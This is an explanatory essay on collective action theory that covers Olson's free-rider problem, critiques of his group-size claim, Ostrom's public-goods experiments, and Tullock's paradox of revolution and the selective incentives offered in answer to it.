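# Selective Incentives, Free Riding and the Paradox of Revolution

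## Why large groups may fail to act on shared interests

A collective action problem exists when all members of a group would gain from a joint effort, but each would gain more by leaving the effort to the others. Such problems arise in the upkeep of shared property, in trade unions and lobbies, and in revolts against a government, whose fall benefits people who stayed at home as well as those who risked their lives. The economist Mancur Olson gave the problem its best-known statement in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He concluded that large groups will usually fail to pursue even the interests that all their members share, unless the members have some other reason to act. Mass movements nevertheless exist, and social scientists still disagree about which step of his argument fails.

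### Two households and a dark lane

Suppose two households share an unlit lane. A lamp costs 10 and is worth 6 to each household. Its light is a public good, a benefit that everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped to produce it. Olson defined a public good as one that, if any member of a group consumes it, cannot feasibly be withheld from the others.

If both households buy a lamp, each pays 10 for light worth 12 and gains 2. If only one buys, it pays 10 for light worth 6 and loses 4, while its neighbour gains 6 without paying. So whatever the neighbour does, a household is 4 better off not buying. If both reason this way, neither buys a lamp and each forgoes the 2 it would have gained had both bought one. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone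 cooperated than if no one did. A household that uses its neighbour's light without buying a lamp is free riding, which means benefiting from a public good without contributing to it.

Olson quotes David Hume, who observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours may agree to drain a meadow they own in common, but that a thousand people could hardly agree to do so, and each would look for an excuse to leave the burden to the others. Olson's book develops this observation into a theory of how group size affects whether people act on shared interests.

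### Olson's condition

Olson rejected what most political scientists of his day assumed, that people with a common interest will organise to pursue it just as individuals pursue their own. He based his model on competitive markets, where every firm wants a higher price but is too small to affect it. Each firm keeps producing as long as another unit is profitable, and together they drive the price down. Olson argued that if these firms will not limit output for the sake of the industry, they will not pay for a lobby to win it a tariff either. He also did not think that strong feeling would overcome this problem. Modern states can appeal to patriotism, ideology and a common culture, yet no major state has financed itself from voluntary contributions.

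According to Olson, a member will supply the good alone when their share of the group's benefit exceeds the ratio of the cost to the total benefit. If lighting a longer lane costs 100 and is worth 1,000 to everyone along it combined, that ratio is 10 per cent. A hotel that receives 15 per cent of the benefit gains 150, so its owner will pay the whole 100 and still be 50 ahead. If 1,000 equal households replaced the hotel and its neighbours, each would gain only 1 from the light, and none would spend 100 to get it.

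Splitting the bill does not solve the problem by itself. If every household contributed 0.1, the contributions would cover the cost and each household would be 0.9 better off. But if the amount of lighting is proportional to the money raised, one household's 0.1 buys a thousandth of the full lighting, which is worth 1 to the lane as a whole but only 0.001 to the household that paid.

Even the hotel will not buy enough lamps to light the lane properly. It receives 15 per cent of each lamp's benefit, so its owner adds lamps only while that share covers the price. Another lamp would cost 10 and be worth 50 to the lane but only 7.5 to the hotel, so nobody installs it. The smaller neighbours already have more light than they would have bought for themselves. They contribute nothing and enjoy benefits worth 850. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he apologised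 for the word's moral overtones. He suggested that it could help explain why large countries bear a disproportionate share of the cost of NATO and the United Nations.

### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

A lane with the hotel on it is a privileged group, one in which at least one member gains enough from the public good to pay for it alone. Olson thought such groups would generally get at least some of what they want, though bargaining over who pays can still go wrong.

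With twenty equal households, each gains 50, so none will pay the full 100 alone. They can split the bill at 5 each, but if one drops out, the others each owe about 5.26. They may notice and stop paying too, and a household that foresees this may keep paying. Olson called this an intermediate group and held that one cannot predict from theory what it will do.

In the lane of 1,000 households, if one household defects, everyone else's bill rises from 0.1 to about 0.1001. No one reacts to so small an increase, so households can defect without fearing how the others will respond. This is a latent group, one so large that no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference. Olson maintained that the members of such a group will not provide the good, however much they all want it, without coercion or a reward separate from the good itself.

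Olson considered a common objection, that members could each pledge to pay on condition that nearly everyone else does. He answered that a member who expects the others to reach the target still gains by withholding a pledge. If the scheme requires everyone to pledge, each member can demand concessions from the rest in return for pledging, and the agreement is likely to collapse in bargaining.

What can move a latent group is a selective incentive, a private reward or penalty that depends on whether a person contributed. It has to be worth more to the person than the contribution costs. Taxes work this way, through the penalty for not paying, and Olson argued that most unions could not survive without some form of compulsory membership. (Somebody must also pay for the incentives, which is a collective action problem of its own.)

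Large voluntary lobbies nevertheless exist, and Olson explained them with his by-product theory. People join such an organisation for something it provides only to members, and its political strength is a by-product of that business. For example, a residents' association on the lane might sell its members cheap household insurance and spend part of the proceeds on pressing the council for street lighting. The members would have bought the insurance anyway. The size of a lobby is therefore poor evidence of how many people care about its cause.

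One weakness of the theory is that a rival insurer that does no lobbying has lower costs and can undercut the association. The arrangement therefore lasts only where the organisation has an advantage that a competitor cannot copy, such as a legal privilege, a trusted name or members who like to see the money go to lobbying. In the last case, the public motive that the theory had excluded helps explain why members pay.

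### Do larger groups do worse?

Olson's often-quoted conclusion was that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". He gave three reasons. As a group grows, each member's share of the benefit shrinks, and it becomes less likely that any one member or handful of members will gain enough to make providing it worthwhile. Larger groups also cost more to organise.

Some of the evidence he offered is thin. He cited a study of committees by the sociologist John James, who found that in one large bank, subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. But managers choose the size of a committee, and small meetings also decide faster for reasons unrelated to free riding.

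Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell raised a more serious objection to the logic in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), arguing that Olson's claim about size is "either tautological or wrong". The claim is a tautology if "large" means that nobody's contribution is noticeable. Olson had seen this problem and, in a footnote, restated the claim as the empirical hypothesis that the goods large groups want cost more than any one member's small share of the benefit. Whether that is true depends on how the cost changes as the group grows.

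A good has what economists call jointness of supply when its cost does not depend on the number of users. For such a good, group size does not affect whether a member gains by paying for it alone. Suppose a group has *n* equal members, and the good costs *k* and is worth *b* to each of them. Olson's condition is that a member's share of the benefit, 1/*n*, must exceed the ratio of cost to total benefit, *k*/(*nb*). The *n* cancels, which leaves *b* > *k*. A person who values a lit lane at 150 will pay 100 to light it whether ten people use it or ten thousand. Newcomers reduce that person's share of the total benefit, but they raise the total in proportion, so the lane is still worth 150 to that person.

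Larger groups are less likely to provide a shared good, as Olson argued, when its cost rises in proportion to the number of users. Oliver and Marwell's example is a university department whose members must share every computer terminal that any of them buys. If half the members want to work at any one time, a department of 10 needs 5 terminals and a department of 100 needs 50. One terminal raises its buyer's own chance of getting a seat by 0.1 in the small department and by 0.01 in the large one. To justify buying a $500 terminal, a member would have to value full access at more than $5,000 in the small department and $50,000 in the large one. Oliver and Marwell accepted Olson's reasoning for goods like this but thought such goods were rare, and they had to invent the sharing rule to make their example work. By contrast, a campaign for a tax loophole may cost the lobbyists the same whether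 one company benefits or a thousand.

For goods of that kind, a larger group can do better because it is more likely to contain someone unusually keen or rich. Oliver and Marwell imagined computer centres deciding whether to join an international network, where one user must pay the whole fee and only one user in a hundred is willing and able to pay it. The chance that a centre with *n* users has at least one such person is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 10 per cent for 10 users, about 60 per cent for 100 and nearly 100 per cent for 1,000.

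Oliver and Marwell also showed that a larger group may need fewer contributors. If everyone will give $5 towards a $125 program, it takes 25 people to fund it. If the amounts people will give are normally distributed around $5 with a standard deviation of $1, the 20 most generous people in a group of 100 can fund it. In a group of 10,000 it takes only 16, because the larger group has more people willing to give well above the average. They left aside the problem of finding those 16 people, which is difficult in a group that large.

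Olson gave a partial answer in the same footnote. He conceded that a group could go on providing the good as it grew if the cost stayed constant, but he called this case "surely empirically trivial" and added that the amount provided would be far below the best amount for the group. He is right about the amount. Each newcomer to the lane makes extra lamps more valuable to the lane as a whole, but the one person who pays has no reason to buy more. Larger groups can therefore fall further short of their optimum, as Olson claimed, even if they are no less likely to act at all.

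Observed protest fits Oliver and Marwell better on the second of those claims. They cite Spilerman's 1970 analysis of Black riots in American cities in the 1960s, which found that the size of the Black population was the main predictor of disorder, and a 1969 study by Scott and El-Assal in which student body size was the only significant predictor of campus demonstrations. Neither result shows that people in larger groups are individually more likely to take part. If the same small proportion of people is ready to protest everywhere, larger places will more often have the minimum number needed for a protest.

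Group size makes little or no difference when a good costs more than anyone in the group would or could pay, a case Oliver and Marwell call extreme but common. The obstacle in that case is the expense. A rich neighbour could afford to buy a lamp but not to overthrow a government.

### Prizes that a group must divide

Oliver and Marwell's argument covers goods that members enjoy without using them up. But many groups fight for something they will have to divide, such as subsidies or access to land, and even Olson's critics had tended to accept his argument in such cases. Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), showed that Olson's argument can fail here too. In their model, several groups compete for a prize that may be any mixture of public and private benefit, and the chance of winning depends on the total effort each group puts in.

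The result depends on how quickly effort becomes burdensome. If each extra hour is as burdensome as the one before, a smaller share of the prize discourages people as Olson supposed. Usually, though, the tenth hour given to a cause is harder to spare than the first. Suppose the burden of an extra hour rises with the square of the hours already given, and compare a group of 10 with a group of 100 seeking the same sum of money. A member of the larger group stands to receive a tenth as much. If an extra hour changes the odds of success equally in both groups, that member gives about a third as many hours as a member of the smaller group, rather than a tenth, because the early hours are easier to spare. With ten times as many people, the larger group gives about three times as many hours in total.

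Esteban and Ray find that, in general, larger groups are more effective, however private the prize, if the cost of effort rises at least as steeply as a quadratic function. If the cost rises less steeply, the prize must be public to some minimum degree for larger groups to be more effective, and that minimum falls towards zero as the cost curve approaches the quadratic. They expected the effect to be strongest among poorer people, who contribute time because they have little money and find it hard to borrow. The result also makes sense of the maxim "divide and conquer", which would be bad advice to rulers if smaller groups were more effective.

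In the model, the marginal cost of effort starts at zero, so everyone has reason to contribute at least a little. This assumption fits signing a petition fairly well, but in dangerous causes even the smallest contribution can require a serious sacrifice. Many people may then give nothing, and a large group loses the advantage of its many small efforts.

### What people do when free riding pays

All of these models accept Olson's assumption that individuals act on self-interested calculation, but they dispute what follows from it. In *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (2000), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom questioned the assumption itself. She called the claim that no self-interested person in a large group will voluntarily contribute to a public good the "zero contribution thesis", and compared it with the results of a quarter century of laboratory experiments.

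In the usual experiment, each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. In Ostrom's example, every 10 units a player contributes pays 5 units to each member of the group, including the contributor. With ten players, the group receives 50 units, but the contributor loses 5. A player who cares only about money contributes nothing, and this holds in every round of a repeated game if everyone knows when it will end.

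Actual players contribute between 40 and 60 per cent of their money in a single game or in the first round of a repeated one. Contributions decline in later rounds, and more than 70 per cent of players give nothing in a final round that the experimenters have announced in advance. People who expect others to cooperate are more likely to cooperate, which should not happen if they see the game as a prisoner's dilemma. Players will also spend their own money to punish those who give less than the average, even in the last round, when punishment can no longer bring them any return.

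Ostrom concluded that populations contain several types of people. Alongside the egoists of Olson's theory there are conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as enough others do, and willing punishers, who sanction free riders even at a loss to themselves. On this view, contributions slowly decline because disappointed cooperators reduce theirs. She also reported that field researchers find the temptation to free ride everywhere, and that participants monitored and penalised one another in every long-lasting community scheme for managing a shared resource that she knew of. This supports Olson's claim that penalties are needed but contradicts his view of where they must come from, since the members themselves supply them.

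In a game among ten people, a contribution visibly changes what everyone receives, so the players are an intermediate group in Olson's terms, for which he made no firm prediction. The experiments challenge the assumption that people weigh only their own gains, but they are much weaker evidence of how a latent group of a hundred thousand strangers would behave. The prediction that no one will contribute also assumes, as Ostrom (2009) later spelled out, that players decide independently and at the same time, that no outside authority enforces agreements, and that the game is played only once. She noted that when people meet repeatedly without knowing when the meetings will end, the presence of a few who do not calculate strictly can give even strict calculators a reason to cooperate.

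### Cheaper communication

Olson counted the expense of communicating and bargaining among the obstacles that grow with a group's size. On the lane of 1,000 households, the light is worth 900 more than it costs, so if an organiser had to spend 1 on contacting each household, the entire gain would be used up. When Olson wrote, reaching a thousand people required postage, telephone calls and paid organisers. Group messages that cost almost nothing remove most of this obstacle.

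They can also change which contributions people notice. Olson defined noticeability by the information and arrangements a group actually has, and he allowed that a group might publicise who had and had not paid. He knew of no group that had achieved much this way beyond improving information. A public list of contributors is now very easy to produce, and with one, a household on the lane might expect its neighbours to react if it did not pay. That moves some latent groups into the intermediate class, where the good may or may not be provided. It does not change the return on a contribution. The household still pays 0.1 for light worth 0.001 to itself, and only the reactions of others can make up the difference. The experiments that Ostrom reviewed give some reason for caution about how strong those reactions will be. Players who talked face to face cooperated far more, through to the last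 round, but promises sent through computer terminals had a much weaker effect.

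## The paradox of revolution: one rebel's calculation

The temptation to free ride is much stronger in a rebellion than with neighbourhood street lighting, because people who leave a rebellion to others may save their own lives rather than just a small bill. In *The paradox of revolution*, the economist Gordon Tullock (1971) applied Olson's reasoning to rebellion and concluded that almost nobody joins one for the sake of its public benefits. The paradox of revolution is the conflict between this argument and the fact that mass rebellions happen.

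### What joining is worth

Consider a shopkeeper who lives under a dictatorship when an uprising begins. Her net gain from joining, compared with staying at home, is

*pV* + *sR* − (1 − *s*)*F* − *C* + *E*

*V* is the value of success to her, and *p* is the amount by which her joining raises the probability of success. That probability is *s*. If the uprising succeeds she receives a private reward *R*, such as a job in the new government, and if it fails she suffers a punishment *F*. *C* is the cost of taking part whatever the outcome, including lost earnings and the risk of injury. *E* is the satisfaction of taking part. She joins if the total is above zero. (Tullock also considered people who fight for the government, with rewards and punishments of their own.)

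Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024), in *Revolutions and rational choice*, explain the first term by separating three cases. If the rebels are strong enough to win without her, she gets the better government whether or not she joins. If they are so weak that they lose even with her help, she does not get it either way. Joining brings her *V* only if the two sides are so evenly matched that one more person decides the outcome. The value of the new government must therefore be multiplied by *p*, the probability of that last case.

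Suppose a better government would be worth 50,000 to a potential rebel, the uprising has a 20 per cent chance of success, and she has a one in a million chance of deciding the outcome. Taking part costs her 500 and gives her no satisfaction, and for the moment assume that the government punishes nobody. The public benefit then adds only 0.05 to her expected gain from taking part. If she receives a private reward only when the uprising succeeds, that reward has to exceed about 2,500 to cover the 500.

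Now suppose the government will punish the rebels if they are defeated, and that the punishment costs each rebel 10,000. The uprising has an 80 per cent chance of failing, so her expected punishment is 8,000 and the reward must exceed about 42,500. That is almost as much as the new government is worth to her, and the rebels would have to promise it to every recruit in her position.

Changing *V* makes very little difference. If the new government were worth a hundred times as much to her, the public benefit would still add only 5. Even with no punishment, she would need a one-in-a-hundred chance of deciding the outcome for the original 50,000 to cover the cost of 500. The odds of success matter far more. If they rose from 20 to 40 per cent, the reward she needed would fall from about 42,500 to about 16,250.

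The economist David Henderson points out in an Econlib profile of Tullock that a ruthless government can concentrate the costs of a revolution on the individuals who took part.

### The five premises

The argument depends on five premises:

1. Those who stay out share the benefits.
2. One person's part does not noticeably change the chance of success.
3. Joining costs more than staying out.
4. People weigh only their own gains and losses.
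5. Each decides alone, and joining does not become worthwhile because others join.

If the shopkeeper will share the benefits whether or not she joins, they give her a reason to join only to the extent that she makes success more likely. She barely does, so *pV* is close to zero and her decision depends on the private terms. Those add up to a loss, because effort and punishment outweigh any reward or satisfaction. She counts only her own gains and losses, not her neighbours', and the total stays negative however many others join. Everyone in her position reasons the same way, so nobody rebels.

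Each of the main answers to the paradox contradicts at least one of these premises. An organisation that pays its recruits, or punishes people who refuse to help, can make joining a better choice than staying out. So can a government that kills people whether or not they rebel. If the rebels can keep the fruits of victory, such as confiscated land, for their own supporters, then those who stay out do not share the benefits. Some people believe that their own participation makes a noticeable difference. Those who act from moral duty or concern for others are not weighing only their own gains and losses. Finally, people do not decide alone in threshold models, where they join once enough others have, or in accounts of recruitment through friends and existing organisations.

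Even a weak concern for others can justify joining a revolution. Shadmehr, in *Protest Puzzles*, accepts that a revolution is purely a public good and that one person has little influence on it, but assumes that citizens value one another's gains at a fraction of their own. In a larger country the shopkeeper is less likely to decide the outcome, but more people benefit if she does. In Shadmehr's model, a citizen on the verge of joining considers every level of turnout equally likely, so in a country of a million people the chance that the uprising is exactly one person short is about one in a million. If she values each fellow citizen's gain of 50,000 at 1 per cent of her own, a successful revolution is worth about 500 million to her. A one in a million chance of deciding it is then worth about 500, which just covers the cost of taking part.

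If she also faces the punishment of 10,000, she would have to value other people's gains at about 17 per cent of her own. The result also depends on her being very unsure how many people will turn out. If she is confident that turnout will fall far short of what the uprising needs, her chance of deciding the outcome is much smaller than one in a million, and a modest concern for others will not be enough to justify joining.

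### Why Tullock expected coups

The calculation is different for a colonel in the palace guard. Suppose his joining would raise the chance of success by two percentage points, and the plotters offer him a ministry worth 100,000. With the other figures unchanged, the better government adds 1,000 to his total and the ministry adds 20,000. Subtracting 8,500 for effort and expected punishment leaves him 12,500 ahead. Without the ministry he would be 7,500 behind and would stay out, despite his influence.

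Tullock inferred that the people who overthrow governments mostly expect office or some other private gain. He observed that in most revolutions these people had been high officials of the government they overthrew. On this view, the public benefit is a by-product, as in Olson's account of lobbies. Dempster, Ekelund and Thornton (2023) therefore call it the by-product theory of revolution in *Understanding the timing and outcome of the Russian Revolution*.

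Officials also find it harder to stay neutral, because a new ruler may punish a colonel who failed to help, while a shopkeeper who keeps quiet is fairly safe whoever wins. *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution* (Apolte, 2015) quotes Tullock's later advice that most ordinary people should remain inactive in a struggle for power, but that most members of the government would be unwise to stay neutral. A small group of officials can also conspire more easily than a crowd, and a promise of office is more believable when only a few people receive it.

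Plotters still face a collective action problem. Dictators make it illegal to discuss overthrowing them, so a discontented lieutenant may never learn that his colleagues are discontented too. Tullock thought that insiders could sometimes overcome this problem but that the public almost never could. In *Autocracy* (1987) he ruled out a popular overthrow wherever the police and army were reasonably efficient and "willing to shoot to kill".

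The frequency of coups is weaker evidence for his theory than it may seem. Insiders have a better chance of gaining office, but they also have weapons, information and access to the ruler, so they might lead most successful overthrows even if they acted from conviction.

Looking at who takes power after a revolution can also be misleading about who brought down the old government. When Tunisia's president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, fell in January 2011, Henderson argued on Econlib (2011) that the case fitted Tullock's account of insiders replacing insiders, because a long-standing ally of Ben Ali was to form the next government. But the ally's new role does not show that insiders removed Ben Ali, who fell during mass protests. Apolte lists Tunisia among the cases that appear to conflict with Tullock's theory.

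### Misery and revolt

Tullock also inferred that popular misery does not predict revolt. Misery makes a new government more valuable to the shopkeeper, but that value hardly affects her decision. He argued that historians nevertheless write so much about oppression and poverty because the private payoffs of revolution seem unimportant to them compared with its public aims. Historians do not receive the jobs that successful rebels get or serve the prison sentences of those who fail.

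Dempster and colleagues applied this reasoning to Russia in 1917. Before the First World War, the country's economy was modernising, income inequality was middling by the standards of the time, and government debt had fallen sharply relative to output. If hardship caused revolutions, they argue, the risk of one should have been falling.

The economist Morris Silver argued in 1974 that revolutionaries tend to come from the educated professions, whose members can hope for posts in a new government and have less wealth to lose than aristocrats. According to the Russian census of 1897, about 5 per cent of the population, or almost seven million people, worked in trades or professions, and economic development was enlarging this group. Silver also thought that political reforms made revolution more likely, because potential rebels saw them as a sign of weakness.

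The Russian case is good evidence that years of improvement do not protect a regime, but much weaker evidence about what the revolutionaries wanted. Dempster and colleagues had no data on the rewards that individuals expected, and they acknowledge that they could weigh the causes only by narrative. Most of the improvement they describe came before 1914, whereas the tsar fell after more than two years of war. The events that forced him out began with strikes and protests by workers, few of whom can have expected a government post.

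### Uprisings that nobody intended

In *Autocracy*, Tullock wrote that he saw little prospect of domestic uprisings overthrowing the communist governments of Eastern Europe. Two years later those governments began to fall, most of them amid large and almost entirely peaceful protests. Apolte does not think Tullock's account can be made to fit the fall of the Berlin Wall. He thinks it can still be made to fit Poland, because the trade union Solidarity was by then almost an institution, led by prominent intellectuals and religious leaders.

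Apolte argues that Tullock's mistake was to assume that people who bring down a government must have been trying to do so. Suppose the shopkeeper would enjoy joining a historic march, and values that enjoyment at 300 whether or not the government falls. An expected punishment of 8,000 keeps her at home. Then word spreads that the police are holding back, and the punishment she would face if the protest failed drops from 10,000 to 200. The chance of success is still 20 per cent, so her expected punishment is now 160. If an evening's march costs her 50, she gains 90 by going.

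Her presence makes punishment a little less likely for the next person, who may then join as well. The crowd can grow very quickly once people expect it to be large enough. The value of a new government plays no part in anyone's decision, though the marchers may be delighted if the old one falls.

A crowd cannot remove a ruler while the army remains loyal and is prepared to shoot. Apolte therefore added a military commander who wants to keep his post. Ordering troops to fire is risky for the commander because his subordinates may refuse. He would not have to give that order if a challenger to the ruler could persuade the protesters to go home. Suppose the commander has a 60 per cent chance of keeping his post if he stays loyal. If he backs the challenger instead, his chance is 80 per cent if the challenger calms the protests and 30 per cent if not. Switching gives him a better chance of keeping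 his post when the challenger is more than 60 per cent likely to calm the protests.

In this way a mass protest can cause what looks like a coup. Apolte contrasts China in 1989, where the leadership had good reason to expect the army to obey an order to shoot, with East Germany, where the leadership had serious doubts.

Apolte nevertheless agrees with Tullock that misery does not explain revolution. Protests spread when enough people expect others to join, and they succeed when commanders change sides. He maintains that neither depends on how deprived the population is, so a mildly discontented country may have a revolution while a desperate one never does.

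This claim is stronger than his argument can support. He presents no data comparing more and less deprived countries. He also accepts that deprivation is necessary for mass protest, which would make revolts more common where people are deprived than where nobody is. And if hardship makes people angrier, they may get more satisfaction from marching, so a smaller crowd would be enough to set off a larger one. His model does explain why misery is not sufficient for a revolt and why it poorly predicts when one will happen.

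### Which premise is false?

Mass revolutions have occurred, so if the argument is valid, at least one of its premises must be false. Courtois and colleagues make this point by calling the paradox "veridical", a term they take from the philosopher W. V. Quine. They mean that the reasoning is correct but the result is absurd, because vast numbers of people have in fact taken part in revolutions. (Quine himself used the word for surprising conclusions that turn out to be true, which this one does not.)

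A defender of Tullock could reply that many supposed mass revolutions were coups with crowds in the background. That may be right about who took power, but people in those crowds also ran risks, most of them with no prospect of office, and Tullock's argument implies that they should have stayed at home.

A more plausible reply is that the premises are true of most people most of the time. In a country of 80 million, a crowd of 800,000 is 1 per cent of the population, and all five premises might hold for the other 99 per cent. Mass revolutions therefore show that some premise fails for some people, but not which premise, and different participants may be exceptions to different ones.

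### Can satisfaction explain anything?

The easiest way to reconcile the calculation with mass revolutions is to assume that *E*, the satisfaction of taking part, is large enough. Tullock included an "entertainment" value of participation but thought people would take only modest risks for it. He considered it important mainly in what he called pseudo-revolutions, such as the student protests of the time.

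Silver replaced entertainment with a broader "psychic income". Courtois and colleagues report that this included a sense of duty to one's class, country, God or humanity, and a taste for conspiracy, violence and adventure. If the shopkeeper faces the full punishment and expects no reward, she will join when her psychic income exceeds about 8,500. But if the only evidence of her psychic income is whether she joined, it cannot explain her choice, because had she stayed at home, we could equally have said it was too low.

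The political theorist Brian Barry had already made this charge against similar theories of voting in *Sociologists, Economists and Democracy* (1970). A single vote almost never decides an election, so some theorists had added a sense of duty to the voter's calculation. Barry objected that nearly all of the explanation then depended on this duty. The theory was consistent with both voting and not voting, but it did not explain why some people felt the duty and others did not. The same objection applies to a rebel's psychic income. Olson had avoided the problem by setting moral incentives aside because he considered them hard to assess empirically.

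The usual reply is that researchers can measure motives independently of the behaviour those motives are supposed to explain. For example, they can ask people about their sense of duty before a protest and then see whether the answers predict who goes. The timing matters because people who have already marched may describe their motives in a way that fits what they did.

Different motives should also lead to different behaviour. Shadmehr distinguishes the pleasure of having taken part in a movement that succeeds from the relief of expressing a grievance, which people can feel even if the movement fails. The pleasure works like a private reward, so it should draw more people when the odds of success improve. People seeking relief should respond to better odds only if those odds also reduce the risk of punishment.

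Evidence can count against a theory that specifies in advance which motives matter and how strong they are. Tullock's version meets this standard because it predicts that people will not face gunfire merely for the satisfaction of taking part. Shadmehr remarks that theories based on psychological rewards imply there was never a paradox to resolve, since they assume that participants receive a private benefit or that participating leaves them no worse off on balance. If an independently measured sense of duty predicts who joins, the formula can include it in *E*. But Tullock would then have been wrong about those rebels' motives, since they took serious risks without expecting office or any other material reward.

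## Private rewards, punishments and the people who organise them

Someone has to supply selective incentives such as jobs, land and protection, whereas a rebel who acts from duty needs no one to provide the motive. A movement that controls these incentives can refuse them to people who stay at home. The first premise, that those who stay out share the benefits, therefore doesn't apply to them, because the shopkeeper receives them only if she joins.

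Courtois and colleagues describe a typology of incentives that the political scientist Terry Moe published in 1980. Material incentives are tangible, like pay or land. Solidary incentives are social, and include friendship, status and pressure from others. Purposive incentives rest on moral, religious or political principles. Movements have most control over material incentives, because an organiser can check who turned up before paying anyone. Comrades can also withhold friendship from people who do not take part, but Olson thought social pressure worked only in groups small enough for members to meet face to face. Moral incentives are outside an organiser's control, and are selective only in the sense that people who shirk what they see as their duty do not have a clear conscience.

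Selective incentives can be rewards or penalties. A movement can pay people who join or beat people who refuse, and comrades can admire those who join or ostracise those who refuse. A reward of 50 for joining and a penalty of 50 for refusing give a person the same incentive to join. But rewards and penalties are very different for whoever has to supply them, as Oliver showed in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (1980).

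### Rewards for a few, penalties for nearly everyone

A supplier rewards people who take part and penalises those who do not. Suppose a group has *n* members, *k* of them take part, and each reward or penalty costs *M* to deliver. Rewards cost *Mk* in total and penalties cost *M*(*n* − *k*). Rewards are cheaper when fewer than half the members take part, and penalties are cheaper when more than half do.

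Suppose a banned newspaper has 1,000 sympathisers and needs 10 of them to print it. Rewarding the printers at 50 each would cost 500, while punishing the other 990 sympathisers at the same rate would cost 49,500. Oliver gives lobbying and publishing a newsletter as examples of work that a few people can do for everyone.

A hypothetical strike by 1,000 dockers will fail if more than 20 of them go to work. At 50 per person, rewarding 980 strikers costs 49,000, but punishing 20 strikebreakers costs 1,000. If nobody breaks the strike, the union pays only for making the threat. Penalties are better for maintaining a strike than for starting one, because the threat is cheap only while most dockers comply. If 600 went to work, punishing them would cost the union 30,000, and they would outnumber the strikers.

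Either method would cost 25,000 if the cause needed 500 people. Oliver expected that motivating a moderate fraction of a group to participate would be hardest. Courtois and colleagues write that nobody has asked when coercion would work better than reward. Oliver answered that question for collective action in general more than forty years earlier, but did not apply her answer to revolutions.

A mass uprising is a problem for her scheme because it may need a very large number of people, even if they are only a small proportion of the population. The shopkeeper needed a reward of about 42,500, payable on victory, to cover her risks. Promising that to a crowd of 800,000 would commit the rebels to paying 34 billion. They might control the treasury by then, but their recruits would have to believe the promise beforehand. In *Rational Revolutions*, Wintrobe (2003) says he knew of nobody who attributed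 the mass participation of 1789 or 1989 to selective incentives.

Some rewards cost no more to provide when more people enjoy them. For example, famous folk singers performed at rallies against the Vietnam War, and a song costs the same to perform for a hundred people as for ten thousand. But Oliver notes that most such rewards are worth little to each person and so bring out only low levels of participation. A concert may draw people to a peaceful rally, but it will not keep them there once the police start shooting.

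When each extra reward costs money, organisers have reason to rely on fewer people who each do more. Asking for a large contribution takes about as much effort as asking for a small one, and a title loses its prestige if thousands of people hold it. Oliver thought this helped explain why social movements tend to come under the control of professional staff and a few large donors.

Penalties cause a different problem. If a cause needs 90 per cent of people to comply and 95 per cent are doing so, enforcement is wasted effort. The organisers relax and more people defect, until the cause is in danger and enforcement is worthwhile again. Oliver saw this cycle in the vaccination of schoolchildren.

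People also resent being punished by their own side, especially when they can truthfully claim that their absence did no harm. They may retaliate or stop wanting the group to succeed. Other members stop trusting them and may drive them out, which shrinks the movement just when it depends on numbers. In the 1970s, opponents of school busing in Louisville, Kentucky, threatened other white residents with violence to make them keep their children out of school. Oliver thought such coercion was likely whenever a costly action needs nearly everyone to take part, and she expected groups that use it successfully to have a well-developed ideology that justifies it.

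### Who pays for the incentives?

Suppose the newspaper's sympathisers set up a fund to pay the printers. Each can free ride on the others' donations. Somebody could reward the donors, but then somebody would have to pay for those rewards too. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer used this point in 1970 to dismiss selective incentives as a solution to Olson's problem.

Oliver replied that paying for an incentive can be worthwhile even when contributing directly is not. Suppose the newspaper is worth 800 to a factory owner. Printing it takes ten people, so his labour alone would achieve nothing. But he can hire all ten printers for 500 and come out 300 ahead, which makes the sympathisers a privileged group. Oliver also described chains of incentives, in which charities, for example, flatter business leaders with lunches and newspaper listings so that the leaders will press their employees to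 give.

The regress stops at the factory owner because he has enough money and a large enough stake. Rebellions seldom have such a patron at the start. The philosopher Jon Elster objected in 1989 that selective incentives require an existing group to distribute them, and that how this group forms is as hard to explain as the rebellion. Its first members must agree on a strategy, find the means to carry it out, and face the government's repression alone. Courtois and colleagues call this the first-mover paradox and find it unsolved in much of the literature, including Samuel Popkin's well-known account of organisers in Vietnam who helped only the peasants who joined them.

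Eighteenth-century merchant sailors found a practical way to organise mutinies in small crews. In *Rational Choice, Round Robin, and Rebellion* (2010), the economist Peter Leeson separates the problem of getting people to join a mutiny from the problem of getting someone to start it. Sailors willing to mutiny signed a paper that passed secretly round the crew, and they acted once it had enough names. The first to sign ran the greatest risk if the captain found the paper, so the sailors wrote their names in a circle, known as a round robin, to hide who had signed first.

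The circle of signatures hid from the captain who had signed first, but a shipmate could still inform on the others. Leeson's cases involve crews of about twenty, and he acknowledged that larger examples are hard to find. A conspiracy of thousands would have to show the paper to many more people who might betray it.

### Organisers who profit

The main reply to the regress is that some people gain from organising. In 1971 Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Oran Young defined a political leader as someone who acts to provide a collective good without personally supplying all the resources. Later writers usually call such a person a political entrepreneur and stress that the organiser expects a private gain such as office, income or standing.

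Van Belle (1996), in *Leadership and Collective Action*, applied this idea to revolutions. Leaders get what he called leadership benefits, which include prestige, influence over the movement's aims and a chance to govern the country. People who join later receive much less. Because the leaders' gains are largely private, the free-rider problem need not deter them as it deters followers.

Suppose high office would be worth 500,000 to an organiser and the revolt has a 20 per cent chance of success. The expected gain is 100,000. If organising costs 20,000 and failure would bring a punishment equivalent to 50,000, the expected loss is 60,000, which leaves the organiser with an expected net gain of 40,000 before counting any public benefit. If two organisers had to share the office while each bore the same costs and risks, each would have an expected gain of only 50,000, less than the expected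 loss, and neither would act. Leadership benefits can therefore motivate only a small number of people, and the followers need some other reason to join.

Courtois and colleagues doubt that this small number will always attract enough followers to succeed. Their more serious objection is that people who want to lead do not necessarily become leaders. Van Belle assumes that people who start a demonstration will gain prestige and so go on to run an organisation, but he does not show how this happens. A government may also remove them before they gain any prestige.

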